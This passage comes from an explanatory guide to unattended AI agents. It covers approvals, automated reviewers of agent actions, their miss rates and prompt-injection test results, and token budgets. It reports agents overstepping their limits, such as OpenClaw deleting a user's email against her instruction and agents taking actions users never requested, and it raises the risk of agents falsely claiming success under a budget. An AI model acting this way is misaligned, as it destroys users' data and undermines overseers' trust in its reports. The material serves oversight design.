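Git covers more than a checkpoint does, because it can restore any committed file, whichever tool changed it later. But neither can reverse what an agent has done to a database, an inbox or a bank account.

| What the agent did | Claude Code's /rewind | Git | What else might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited a file with an editing tool | Restores it | Restores any committed version | |
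| Deleted a file with a shell command | Doesn't restore it | Restores any committed version | A separate backup |
| Changed records in a live database | Doesn't restore them | Doesn't restore them | A database backup |
| Sent an email | Can't recall it | Can't recall it | A correction |
| Made a payment | Can't reverse it | Can't reverse it | A refund, if the recipient agrees |

Undoing only some of an agent's changes can cause new problems. For example, an agent working on an online shop might add a discount to every open order at 2 am and change the checkout page to display it. If the owner rewinds in the morning, the old page returns, but the discounts stay in the database. She could restore the database from a midnight backup, but that would also erase every order customers placed since then. She would probably do better to write a command that removes only the discounts, which requires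 a record of the orders the agent changed.

An agent can make such problems less likely by saving irreversible steps for last. For example, it can first prepare the discounts in a test copy of the database, or leave 40 emails as drafts. If the user finds a mistake before the irreversible step, restoring a checkpoint or commit is enough to correct it.

### Resuming after a crash

A machine can fail at any point in a long run, and the agent then needs more than its files to continue. Anthropic describes how it changed Managed Agents to handle such failures. At first, the harness, the session and the agent's working files shared one container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost.

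Anthropic then separated the harness, the event log and the container. The harness records events in the log as the agent works. If the harness crashes, a new one uses the session identifier to open the log and resumes from the last event. If the container crashes, the harness reports the failure to Claude as a tool error, and Claude can try again in a new container. The new container is built from a standard recipe, so edits that existed only in the old one are presumably lost, even though the log shows the agent making them, while commits stored outside the container would survive.

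Resuming is harder when the agent was acting on the outside world. In the kettle recall, suppose the shop owner has now approved the 40 emails and the agent is sending them one at a time. The email service accepts the 25th, but the harness crashes before it records the result.

If the system restarts the whole job, 25 customers receive the email twice. With a log of completed steps, the new harness can skip the first 24 emails, but it can't determine whether the 25th was sent, because the log records the agent's attempt and no reply. Sending it again could produce a duplicate, and skipping it could leave one customer unaware of the fault.

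Changing the order of the steps doesn't solve this. If the harness records the message as sent before sending it, a crash between the two steps leaves a customer without a warning. If it records the message afterwards, a crash between them can cause it to send the message twice. The email service and the log are separate systems, so the harness can't update both in a single step.

The usual solution is to give each outgoing message a unique identifier, as event inboxes do for incoming events, and to save the identifier before sending the message. The identifier for the 25th email might combine the recall number and the customer number. After a crash, the harness repeats the request with the same identifier, and the email service sends the message only if it hasn't already done so.

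The identifier has to be tied to the intended action so that it stays the same on every attempt. If the harness created a random identifier for each attempt, the email service would treat a retry as a new message. The harness should also save the exact text of the message. An ordinary program usually produces the same message when it runs again, but a model may word it differently, and a service may reject a reused identifier with different content, as Cursor does for some of its automations.

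Event-triggered agents need this protection for both incoming events and outgoing requests. The event inbox can discard a second copy of an incoming event, but if an agent finishes its work and crashes just before the inbox marks the event as done, the event still looks unfinished and another run may begin. If the harness builds each outgoing request's identifier from the event's identifier and the action, the second run will produce the same identifiers as the first, and the receiving services can ignore the repeats.

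This works only if the receiving service supports such identifiers and keeps them long enough. If it deletes them after a day and the agent resumes after two, the customer may still get a second email. If the service doesn't support them, the agent can check the sent-mail folder before trying again, although a message still in transit might not appear there. For a large payment, it is safer for the agent to stop and have a person check.

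### What an always-on assistant remembers

An always-on assistant keeps using what it has saved about its owner, whereas a coding job's notes lose most of their value when the job ends. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) date the company's dots to 29 September. These assistants can save private notes from connected apps even before the user makes a request. Since late October, some users in the United States have also been able to text their dot. It uses the same memory for texts as it does in the app, so something it learned from a work calendar could come up in a text.

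Disconnecting an app stops the dot's new access to it but doesn't delete the memories already saved, according to Search Engine Journal, which examined OpenAI's help pages at the end of September. It also reported that users couldn't view or edit those memories individually. If someone connected a work inbox for a week, the dot might still have a note about a colleague's illness months later, and the user would have no list in which to find it.

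A user can reset the dot, but this deletes all its conversations, memories and scheduled tasks. Removing one note about a colleague therefore also means losing the morning calendar check and everything the dot has learned about the user's preferences. It would be sensible to copy the scheduled tasks first. A reset does at least stop any scheduled tasks the user had forgotten.

ChatGPT's ordinary memory gives users finer control by letting them delete a single saved memory. But the same information may exist in several places. OpenAI says that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory created from it, and advises users to delete both, along with any copies in the memory summary, saved files and connected apps. Deletion can take time to spread through the system, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

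As with dots, disconnecting an app from ChatGPT doesn't delete existing chats, files or memories. OpenAI tells users to review every place where the information appears and to disconnect any app that can still supply it. Disconnecting the app first makes sense, because otherwise the assistant could reread the same email and save a new note.

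## When an unattended agent must ask for approval

Restoring a checkpoint cannot undo a mistaken email or payment, so products use approval points, where the agent must wait for a person's consent before acting. During an unattended run, a person may not be available, so vendors increasingly have a second model make most of these decisions.

### Sending an invoice

Suppose a freelance designer has set up a routine in Grok Bot, xAI's assistant, that emails a client an invoice on the first of each month. xAI's help page *Approvals, security, and privacy* (23 November 2026) documents the steps between the assistant deciding to send the invoice and the email going out.

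The designer's standing permissions come first. She chooses which apps to connect, and she can write Custom Rules in plain language. Each rule either lets the assistant take a kind of action without asking or requires it to ask first. If an action matches both kinds of rule, the assistant asks.

An automated check called Auto Review then examines the proposed action. It considers what the designer asked for in her own messages, but doesn't count text from an email or a web page as her request, so a client who writes "send the invoice to my new accountant instead" hasn't authorised anything. Auto Review can also stop an action that one of her rules allows.

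When an action needs the designer's consent, the assistant shows her a card with the proposed operation and its inputs. She can allow it once, deny it, or choose "Always allow", which saves a new rule. After a denial, the assistant doesn't try the action or ask about it again until she sends another message. She can have at most 20 rules that allow actions, and once she reaches that limit, saving another from a card replaces the oldest. The assistant may then ask for approval again in another routine that relied on the old rule.

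The rules are stricter for email from the assistant's own address. Because a routine started the work, the designer's invoice waits as a draft until she presses Send. If she had asked for it in a chat, it would go out as soon as Auto Review allowed it. An email with an attachment that Auto Review can't fully read always waits for her, even if she requested it.

A standing permission can't cover every case. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the 29 October 2026 revision of the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave. In the example, an agent may pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but must still stop in a case involving the supplier's bank details. A rule that checked only the supplier's name and the amount would let through a forged invoice with a thief's account number.

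### What each product asks about

According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, users can set Custom Rules that loosen or tighten what OpenAI's dots may do alone, but these rules can't override the read-only limits on research a dot starts without a request. Anything the dot does with its findings must also pass OpenAI's usual safety checks. Permissions for connected apps carry over from ChatGPT and Codex, so a dot may have more access than its user remembers granting.

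Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet need the user's approval and biometric verification, according to Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*. A dot can also make approved purchases with payment methods saved on merchants' websites, so Tom's Guide recommends one rule that covers all spending. It cautions that telling a dot to keep information private doesn't restrict the dot's access to it. The user has to disconnect the app to restrict access.

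Claude Duet, the assistant that Anthropic released as a research preview in October 2026, asks before it sends messages, makes payments, signs documents or deletes anything. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* reports that automated systems also review its proposed actions. Trading securities and moving money between accounts remain restricted even if the user approves, which protects users who approve carelessly. Only the user can mark a task as complete.

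Meta's Muse relies on permissions that the user sets for each app and on a monitoring system called Sentinel. Shivam reports that Muse can return to the user when a task needs a decision or approval, but doesn't list those tasks or explain what Sentinel does when it detects a problem. Google's Gemini Spark asks for confirmation before high-stakes actions such as spending money or sending email.

Coding agents need a different arrangement, because a long job can include thousands of commands. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. A classifier model checks most other actions and decides whether to allow or block each one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast first stage that tends to block and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages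 and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the decision.

If a user in auto mode asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project), the classifier should block a command that deletes them from the shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) introduces a category of "hard denies", such as sending secrets to an outside destination, that the classifier is designed never to approve. A user who wants such an action must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in August, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that it is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

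Codex has a similar reviewer, called Auto-review, but uses it only for actions that would leave a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the seven cases it denied and stopped to ask the user in the other three. With manual approval, Codex would have stopped 720 times.

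| Product | Runs without asking | Needs consent | Barred | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | Reading permitted sources, saving private notes, and other actions that the rules allow | Purchases | Messages, edits through connected apps and browser control during research nobody requested | Search Engine Journal, September 2026; Tom's Guide, undated |
| Claude Duet | Monitoring connected apps and preparing a daily briefing | Messages, payments, signatures, deletions | Securities trades, transfers between accounts | International Business Times Australia, October 2026 |
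| Muse | Work within the user's app permissions | Some decisions, with no list given | Apps the user hasn't permitted | Shivam, October 2026 |
| Gemini Spark | Background work in Google services | High-stakes actions such as spending or sending email | None listed | Shivam, October 2026 |
| Grok Bot | Most actions, after Auto Review | Actions covered by an ask-first rule, actions Auto Review stops, email from background work | Actions that fail built-in safety checks | xAI, November 2026 |
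| Claude Code auto mode | File reading, edits inside the project, actions the classifier allows | Further actions after repeated blocks | Hard denies, such as leaking secrets | Anthropic, August 2026 |
| Codex Auto-review | Work inside the sandbox, and outside actions the reviewer approves | Some denied actions with no safe alternative | None listed | Trębacz and colleagues, April 2026 |

Other business products require approval more often. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that actions that change data need human approval by default, although the agent's author can change this. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (April 2026) gives editing a spreadsheet and adding a calendar event as examples. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* says the Work agent asks for approval before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. This suits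 someone following the agent's progress, but an overnight job would stop at the first such step.

### When nobody answers

Grok Bot's approval requests have no time limit when the user started the work in a chat. Requests from any other work, such as a routine, expire after half an hour if the user doesn't answer.

For the designer, this means one part of a routine can finish while another expires. Suppose the routine runs at 3 am, drafts the invoice and then asks to update a record in her accounting software. At breakfast the draft is still there, but the approval card for the record update expired at 3:30. The assistant hasn't made the change, so she has to ask it to try again. xAI gives no reason for the limit, but it does stop people from approving an action hours later, when the facts behind it may have changed, such as a purchase at a price that is no longer available.

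The designer can also close a card by accident if she sends a new message in the same chat without answering it, even if her message is about something else. Changing the Auto Review settings closes open cards too. xAI's page doesn't explain whether a routine continues with its other steps while a card is open.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code usually tries another approach before asking the user. It receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer path without getting around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it asks the user. In "headless" mode, where a script runs Claude Code with no interface for questions, it ends the process at either limit instead.

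This limit could end a very long job even if the agent has done nothing wrong. Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4% on its employees' tool calls. At that rate, a headless session would reach 20 mistaken blocks after an average of 5,000 calls (20 / 0.004). Three mistaken blocks in a row would be very unlikely if each were independent, but an agent that keeps trying variations of one harmless command could trigger the same mistake each time.

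Codex also stops automatically after repeated denials. Trębacz and colleagues don't say how many denials trigger the stop or how long a question to the user stays open.

Published accounts of the consumer assistants contain less detail. Duet posts an update when a task needs a decision, but International Business Times Australia doesn't mention a time limit or report whether Duet works on other tasks while it waits. Shivam's article on Muse and Spark and Search Engine Journal's article on dots omit the same details. An unanswered request can apparently stall ChatGPT's event-triggered tasks, since OpenAI lists a pending approval among the reasons a task may have stopped responding. Users can check how any of these assistants handles a delay by assigning a harmless task that needs approval and leaving the request unanswered overnight.

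### How carefully people approve

Asking for approval helps only if the person reads the request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern routine commands that deserve approval, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic tested people's attention to approval prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without their knowing what it measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

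The testers had less to lose than someone working on their own code, so the experiment may exaggerate how careless ordinary users are. The drop from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, though the people who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the product that did better in it.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also suggests that approval becomes a habit. Participants described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A product that uses such clicks to decide when to stop asking could therefore remove prompts because users were tired of them, even if they didn't trust the agent.

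Some users stop the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own Codex users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program. Such rules are easy to create. OpenAI explains that when a user adds a command to Codex's allow list, the software saves a rule so that future runs can skip the prompt. Codex may also suggest a broader rule covering every command that starts the same way.

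Even an attentive user may not learn enough from an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set actions to run without approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, the prompt "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

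Outside programming, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group decided whether to approve each action individually. A second group decided only on actions that an automated reviewer referred to them, and a third first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

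The group with standing rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. These participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% and 46% in the groups without standing rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in the standing-rules group, participants had approved 133.

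The automated reviewer in Yan's study referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, so in that group each one went ahead only if a participant approved it. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Between 84% and 100% of those asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Announcing the trip in public is harder to defend, yet 48% of participants with standing rules who saw that request approved it. Yan assigned some people to the standing-rules group without randomisation, and nothing real was at stake, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

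### How often automated reviewers are wrong

The published error rates vary enormously, mostly because the tests contain different kinds of cases.

| Reviewer and test | Size of test | Unwanted actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, real cases in which the agent overstepped | 52 actions | 17% | Not applicable | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, ordinary work by employees | 10,000 actions | Not given | 0.4% | Anthropic |
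| Claude Code, commands from the tester study | 1,053 commands | 11% | Not given | Anthropic |
| Codex, synthetic cases of overstepping | Not given | 9.7% | Not given | Trębacz and colleagues |

The first row is probably the most relevant to unattended work, because the cases came from real sessions. The sample is small, though, and about nine misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true miss rate between roughly 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to the action. For instance, a user might have said "clean up the PR" without expecting the agent to overwrite shared history.

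*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that leave more room for this mistake. Its 128 scenarios covered jobs such as cancelling tasks and restarting services, and varied in how specific the request was and how much damage the agent could do. Across 253 actions, auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of those it should have stopped and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. BestHub summarises the results in *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

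That result is compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues deliberately made many requests ambiguous. Their rate also covers the whole system, so it would include unwanted edits inside a project, which never reach the classifier. Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in tests with synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research. The higher figure is still the better guide to the risk of leaving an agent alone with a vague instruction.

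A reviewer can also approve a requested command without knowing its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives two examples in which auto mode allowed exactly what the user had asked for, but a deployment tool also overwrote some source code in one, and a database update deleted three tables in the other. The paper's system first runs the command in a sandbox and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. With the report, the reviewer blocked the command in both examples, and the agent then completed the job safely. The median time to approve an action was 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. Sandbox runs work for files and databases, but they can't show how a client will react to an email.

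Anthropic also commissioned a test of attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex's Auto-review. Willison (2026) wrote that he would like more independent confirmation. The test provides little evidence of how much the reviewer helps, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models without one.

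### How often to ask

Frequent approval requests make unattended work impractical and wear out the person answering them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with every request, and finds that sending that reviewer more actions can make the system less safe. This result comes from a model, not a study of people, but it is consistent with the decline among Anthropic's testers.

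Even a good automated reviewer won't stop most dangerous commands if a careless person has the final say. If the reviewer flags 89% of them and the person refuses 17% of those flagged, together they stop only about 15% (0.89 × 0.17). The real figure may be higher, because a person who sees three requests a day will probably read them more closely than one who sees 720. Claude Code and Codex avoid much of this problem by letting the reviewer block an action without asking anyone, though this sometimes blocks something the user wanted.

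If the reviewer misses a mistake, an agent that rarely asks for approval may build on it for hours before anyone looks. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, Anthropic found serious harm that users hadn't explicitly asked for in 2.4% of those in auto mode, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. The lower rate is encouraging, but users chose their own modes and a model graded the harm, so the difference may not come entirely from auto mode.

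People seem to give larger decisions more thought. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably reject some plans because they want a different approach, not because they see a safety problem, but the rejections still suggest that they read the plans. A plan also suits unattended work because the user can approve it before leaving. It can't cover everything the agent will discover later, such as a supplier's new bank details, so irreversible steps still need a separate check.

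Drafts are a good compromise for the designer's invoices. The assistant can prepare all of them overnight without interrupting her, and she can check the names and amounts in one sitting the next morning. Few clients will mind getting their invoices a few hours later. An agent that responds to a failing website can't wait that long, so its owner has to decide in advance which repairs it may make alone.

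## Budgets and limits that end unfinished work

Approval points don't stop an agent that keeps doing permitted work on a task it can't finish. In *Budgets*, a July guide to Anthropic's hosted agents, Avilla (2026) gives two examples: a research task that drifts into reading another hundred web pages, and a coding agent that retries a flaky test until morning. In both cases the owner needs a hard limit, which ends or pauses the run even if the task is unfinished. Avilla warns that without one, the owner learns about the extra spending from the invoice.

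### What a limit can count

Tokens are the easiest thing to count because the model's provider reports them after every call. But for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, an output token costs three to four times as much as an input token, according to *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026). A spending cap accounts for such price differences by converting tokens into money.

A time limit has to specify whether waiting counts. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), offers both options. Its time limit counts all elapsed time, while its working limit excludes time spent waiting for busy servers or other shared resources. Someone who needs an answer by 8 am would need the time limit. UK AISI also suggests a separate timeout for each command, so that one stuck command can't use up the whole run.

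A cap on turns is simple to enforce, but turns vary in size. Nuko Nova Dynamics' *Run a goal under budget*, the guide to a third-party plugin, describes a large code revision limited to three million tokens, four hours and, by default, 50 automatic continuations. The plugin paused the work after 47 minutes because the run had used all 50 continuations, though only 54% of its tokens. At the same rate, the tokens would have lasted about 87 minutes.

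A cap on how many agents run at once limits the rate of spending but not the total. Ten agents can use as much of a budget in one hour as one agent uses in ten hours. The vendor or whoever configures the harness can set the cap, which usually makes new work wait instead of ending work in progress.

A subscription's usage allowance applies to the whole account rather than to a single job. The vendor sets it and applies it automatically. OpenAI includes Codex in its ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business, Edu and Enterprise plans, so an overnight job can stop because its owner used Codex heavily that afternoon. Codex then marks the goal as usage-limited, so the owner can see that the job didn't stop because of its own budget.

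### How a Codex goal runs out of tokens

Codex has enabled goals by default since version 0.133.0, according to Vaughan, but a goal's token budget is a separate setting. Vaughan mentions an "implicit default budget" in one example, but in the source code, as 60ke and patleeman read it, the budget field is optional and a goal has no token cap if the field is empty. In its guide to following a goal, OpenAI encourages users to leave Codex working for many hours and doesn't mention a budget. A user who relied only on that guide might have no limit except the plan's allowance.

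If the user sets a budget, Codex records the thread's token count at the start of each turn. After each tool call, it adds the tokens the agent has used since the last record to the goal's total. The same database update compares the total with the budget. Codex also counts seconds but caps only tokens.

Suppose the budget is 200,000 tokens and the agent has used 196,000. It then reads a long log file, which takes another 9,000 and brings the total to 205,000, so Codex changes the goal's status from active to budget-limited. The agent exceeds the budget because Codex counts a step's tokens only after the step is complete.

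Codex then adds a wrap-up prompt to the conversation. In the text that 60ke quotes, the prompt instructs the model not to start "new substantive work" and to finish the turn soon. It also tells the model to summarise its progress, list the remaining work or obstacles, and leave the user with a clear next step. Codex sends this prompt once per goal and skips it if the model has just marked the goal complete. The tokens used for wrapping up still count towards the total.

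When the turn ends, Codex doesn't start another because the goal is no longer active. The goal's status distinguishes a forced stop from success. Shi points out that if the tokens run out just short of a latency target, the goal is budget-limited, not complete. If the agent finishes within its budget, Codex has it report the final token use and time, such as 3,250 of 10,000 tokens and 75 seconds.

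The wrap-up prompt is only an instruction, so it doesn't cut the turn off. *Codex CLI /goal* (Vaughan, 2026) calls it a soft stop and cautions that one large turn can exceed the budget. A model that ignored the prompt could presumably keep calling tools until it ended the turn itself. Users who need a firm limit will need a separate one.

Users can change the budget during a run. Setting it below the amount already used ends the work immediately, except for the wrap-up. In the version that patleeman describes, replacing the objective resets the usage count to zero, so someone who rewrites the goal every evening could use several times the budget on a single job.

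Setting a token budget involves a lot of guesswork. In two guides from May 2026, Vaughan suggests different budgets for a medium-sized job, 150,000 to 500,000 tokens in one and 500,000 to two million in the other. He offers both as rough starting points.

### One budget for several agents

A goal's budget applies to one thread, but Codex can start helper agents in their own threads. OpenAI therefore built a second kind of budget that covers the main agent and all its helpers. In August 2026, it was in an alpha version of Codex and off by default. The user sets a total in a configuration file, and every thread subtracts its usage from that total after each response.

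The user can also give different weights to the text the model writes and the new text it reads. For example, the model might read 50,000 new tokens and write 2,000 in one response. With a weight of 0.1 for reading and 1 for writing, the response uses 7,000 tokens of the budget. With a weight of 1 for both, it uses 52,000. If the limit is 100,000, the agents could make 14 such responses before running out in the first case and one in the second.

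The sources disagree about the default weights. Vaughan lists 0.1 for reading, but the OpenAI code contributor rka-oai gives 1.0 for both weights in *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)* (2026). It is therefore safer for users to set the weights themselves.

Each agent receives the remaining total with its first request and reminders as the total falls. Vaughan's sample settings send reminders at 65,536 tokens, 32,768 and so on down to 512. The last few may come too late to help. At a weight of 0.1, an agent with 512 tokens left would exhaust the budget by reading 5,120 tokens of new text, leaving none for its summary.

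This budget has no wrap-up turn. In *[codex] abort turns when rollout budgets expire (token budget 3/3)* (2026), rka-oai explains that a turn aborts when one of its responses exhausts the budget, and that the other agents stop when they next report their usage. An agent can finish its current response first. Vaughan concludes that it writes any pending files and stops cleanly, but rka-oai doesn't promise that. If an agent needs two responses to change two related files, the abort could leave only one of them changed.

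Resuming the session also starts a new budget, at least in the August version. A script that resumed an aborted session five times could spend six times the limit.

### Caps in Anthropic's tools and in Ralph loops

Developers who build agents with Anthropic's Agent SDK can cap the number of turns in a run or its cost. A turn here is one round of tool use, not everything between two user messages. Neither cap is set by default. Without one, the agent runs until Claude decides it has finished, which Anthropic warns can take a long time on prompts such as "improve this codebase".

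When the agent reaches a cap, the run stops and the developer's program receives an error result, with separate labels for the turn limit and the spending limit. The program can then alert someone or start another run. In one of Anthropic's examples, a two-turn limit would have stopped the agent after it looked at the code but before it edited anything.

Anthropic also offers a token countdown, described in *Task budgets*, that shows the model how much it has left for reasoning, tool calls, tool results and output. The countdown is advisory, and it is a beta feature that developers must turn on. *Task budgets countdown*, from the documentation of Bernstein, a tool that coordinates agents, explains that without a countdown a model "writes one more file" and the software cuts it off. Bernstein starts every message with a line listing the tokens, money and steps remaining. A developer could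 combine the two methods by showing the model a countdown from 450,000 tokens and enforcing a spending cap equal to about 500,000, which would leave the model room to finish before the cutoff.

In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, the developer sets a maximum cost for a session. Anthropic adds up the token costs of every thread in the session at list prices, and when the total reaches the maximum, the session pauses instead of ending. The developer can then raise or remove the maximum. Pausing avoids throwing away a nearly finished job, but the job may sit idle all night until someone decides whether to continue.

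A company can also set one spending limit for many jobs. Anthropic's *Set a spend limit* describes such a limit for Claude Tag, which lets people work with Claude in Slack channels. The organisation pays from a shared balance and sets a monthly maximum. The limit protects the budget, but one expensive job early in the month could leave too little for everyone else.

In a Ralph loop, whoever writes the script has to set the limit. A counter that stops the loop after 30 restarts takes only a few lines of code. If each restart begins with an empty history, the agent has no record of which attempt it is on unless the script adds the number to the prompt. Docker lets users of its own agent combine limits on cost, tokens and time. Users have to be watching to benefit from the sidebar, which shows how much of each limit the run has used and turns amber, then red, as a limit approaches.

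| Limit | Who sets it | On by default | Who sees it | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens for one Codex goal | User | No | The agent, in each continuation prompt | 60ke, undated |
| Tokens for a group of Codex agents | User | No | The agents, in reminders | Vaughan, August 2026 |
| Advisory token countdown for Claude | Developer | No | The agent, throughout the task | Anthropic, undated |
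| Turns or dollars in the Agent SDK | Developer | No | The developer's program, in the final result | Anthropic, undated |
| Dollars for a Managed Agents session | Developer | No | The developer's program, in usage updates | Avilla, July 2026 |
| Dollars, tokens or time in Docker's agent | User | No | The user, in a sidebar | Docker, undated |
| Continuations in a third-party plugin | Plugin's default setting | Yes, 50 | The user, in the goal's status | Nuko Nova Dynamics, undated |
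| Usage allowance of a Codex plan | OpenAI | Yes | The user, in the goal's status | Shi, undated |

### A job that needs more than its budget

Suppose the team migrating 47 components has set a budget of 650,000 tokens. The agent uses 60,000 to find the components and plan the work, then 20,000 on each one. The whole job needs

60,000 + 47 × 20,000 = 1,000,000 tokens.

The budget covers (650,000 − 60,000) / 20,000 = 29.5 components, so it runs out halfway through the 30th. At that point the agent has removed that component's call to the old interface but hasn't finished connecting it to the new one.

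With a Codex goal, the model receives the wrap-up prompt at this point and has to decide whether completing the component counts as new work. If it spends another 10,000 tokens on the component and 5,000 on a summary, it ends at 665,000, about 2% over budget. The team returns to 30 working components, a list of the 17 that remain and a goal marked budget-limited. The model might instead undo the unfinished edit and leave 29 working components, and the next agent would still know where to start.

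An abrupt cut leaves 29 working components and a broken one. The error label shows that the run reached its limit, but not which component the agent was working on. The next agent has to search the code again, but a search for the old interface won't find the broken component because its call to that interface is already gone. If that component has no tests of its own, the agent could count it as finished.

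Regular commits and a running list of finished components remove most of the danger of losing work when a run reaches its limit. If the agent commits after each component, the team loses only 10,000 tokens' worth of work.

Migrating the remaining 17 components will take at least 340,000 more tokens, regardless of how the first run ended. If the team had first migrated three components as a trial, it could have seen that each took about 20,000 tokens and set a budget of a little over a million.

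### Whether a visible limit makes agents rush

Anthropic presents its countdown as a way to get a model to drop optional work and save its results before the budget runs out. A model that can see its budget might also skip tests, or claim to have finished while it still has tokens left. OpenAI seems to have had this risk in mind when it wrote the continuation prompt for Codex goals, which includes the reminder that ending a turn "does not require shrinking the objective to what fits now". Both sources show what the companies intended but include no measurements of how agents responded.

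Anthropic saw "context anxiety" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that a model's belief about its context window limit can affect when it stops working. This is the closest evidence on how models respond to budgets, but the effect may not carry over to token budgets or to newer models.

Agents also stop early when they have plenty of their budget left, as Zeng and colleagues found with time limits. But their study doesn't show what the same agents would have done without a limit.

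A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle whether seeing a low remaining budget makes agents cut corners. Researchers would give three groups of agents the same tasks under the same generous cap. The first group would see the true countdown, the second would see no countdown, and the third would see a false one showing much less remaining. If the third group skipped more tests or made more false claims of success than the first, the displayed number would be the cause. The second group would show how much work agents lose when the cap ends a run without warning.

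### Pricing and the choice of limits

A vendor that charges by the token earns more when an agent keeps running, so it has a reason to leave limits high or switched off. Under a fixed monthly fee, the vendor pays for the extra computing and has a reason to set limits low. Either kind of vendor may lose customers by going too far, whether through very large bills or jobs that keep stopping halfway.

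The defaults only partly fit this argument. Anthropic's Agent SDK has no spending cap unless the developer sets one, and Anthropic describes the cap as a way to limit API costs, which customers pay by usage. Subscription products such as ChatGPT limit how often scheduled tasks can run. But Codex is also included in ChatGPT subscriptions, and its goal budgets are off by default. The plan's usage allowance may be enough to limit OpenAI's costs, whatever budget the user sets.

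Vendors also have innocent reasons for leaving caps off. A default low enough to prevent waste would interrupt legitimate long jobs, and developers know better than the vendor what their work is worth. Anthropic calls a budget "a good default for production agents", which is advice against its short-term interest in selling tokens. OpenAI's record is mixed. According to Vaughan, it closed a proposal for a full cost-tracking module without shipping one, then built the narrower shared budget.

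None of this shows why a company chose a particular default. Better evidence would come from comparing one product's limits for subscribers with its limits for customers who pay by the token, or from checking whether a vendor changes its limits when it changes its prices. Until someone does that, it is reasonable to suspect that pricing influences the defaults, and users can set their own caps in response.

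## How people stop a running agent

A budget eventually ends a run, but a person who sees an agent doing damage needs to stop it sooner. Suppose a shop owner has an agent that sets prices on an online marketplace. At 3 pm she notices lamps on sale for £3 instead of £30. The agent has already changed 400 prices. Two helper agents are working on other categories, a script is uploading more prices in the background, a supplier's new price list is waiting in the event inbox, and a timer will wake the agent at 6 pm.

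Someone whose agent has changed 400 prices in a shop can stop it in several ways, though none of them restores the old prices. Interrupting the turn stops what the model is doing now. Pausing the task or cancelling its schedule prevents later runs. Deleting the agent removes its saved instructions, and revoking its access keeps it from changing prices even if it is still running. If the shop has a company account, an administrator may be able to switch the feature off for everyone.

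### The OpenClaw email case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence group, couldn't stop OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini, from deleting her email. In her posts, which Willison reproduced, she says she told it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she says the agent lost her instruction during that step.

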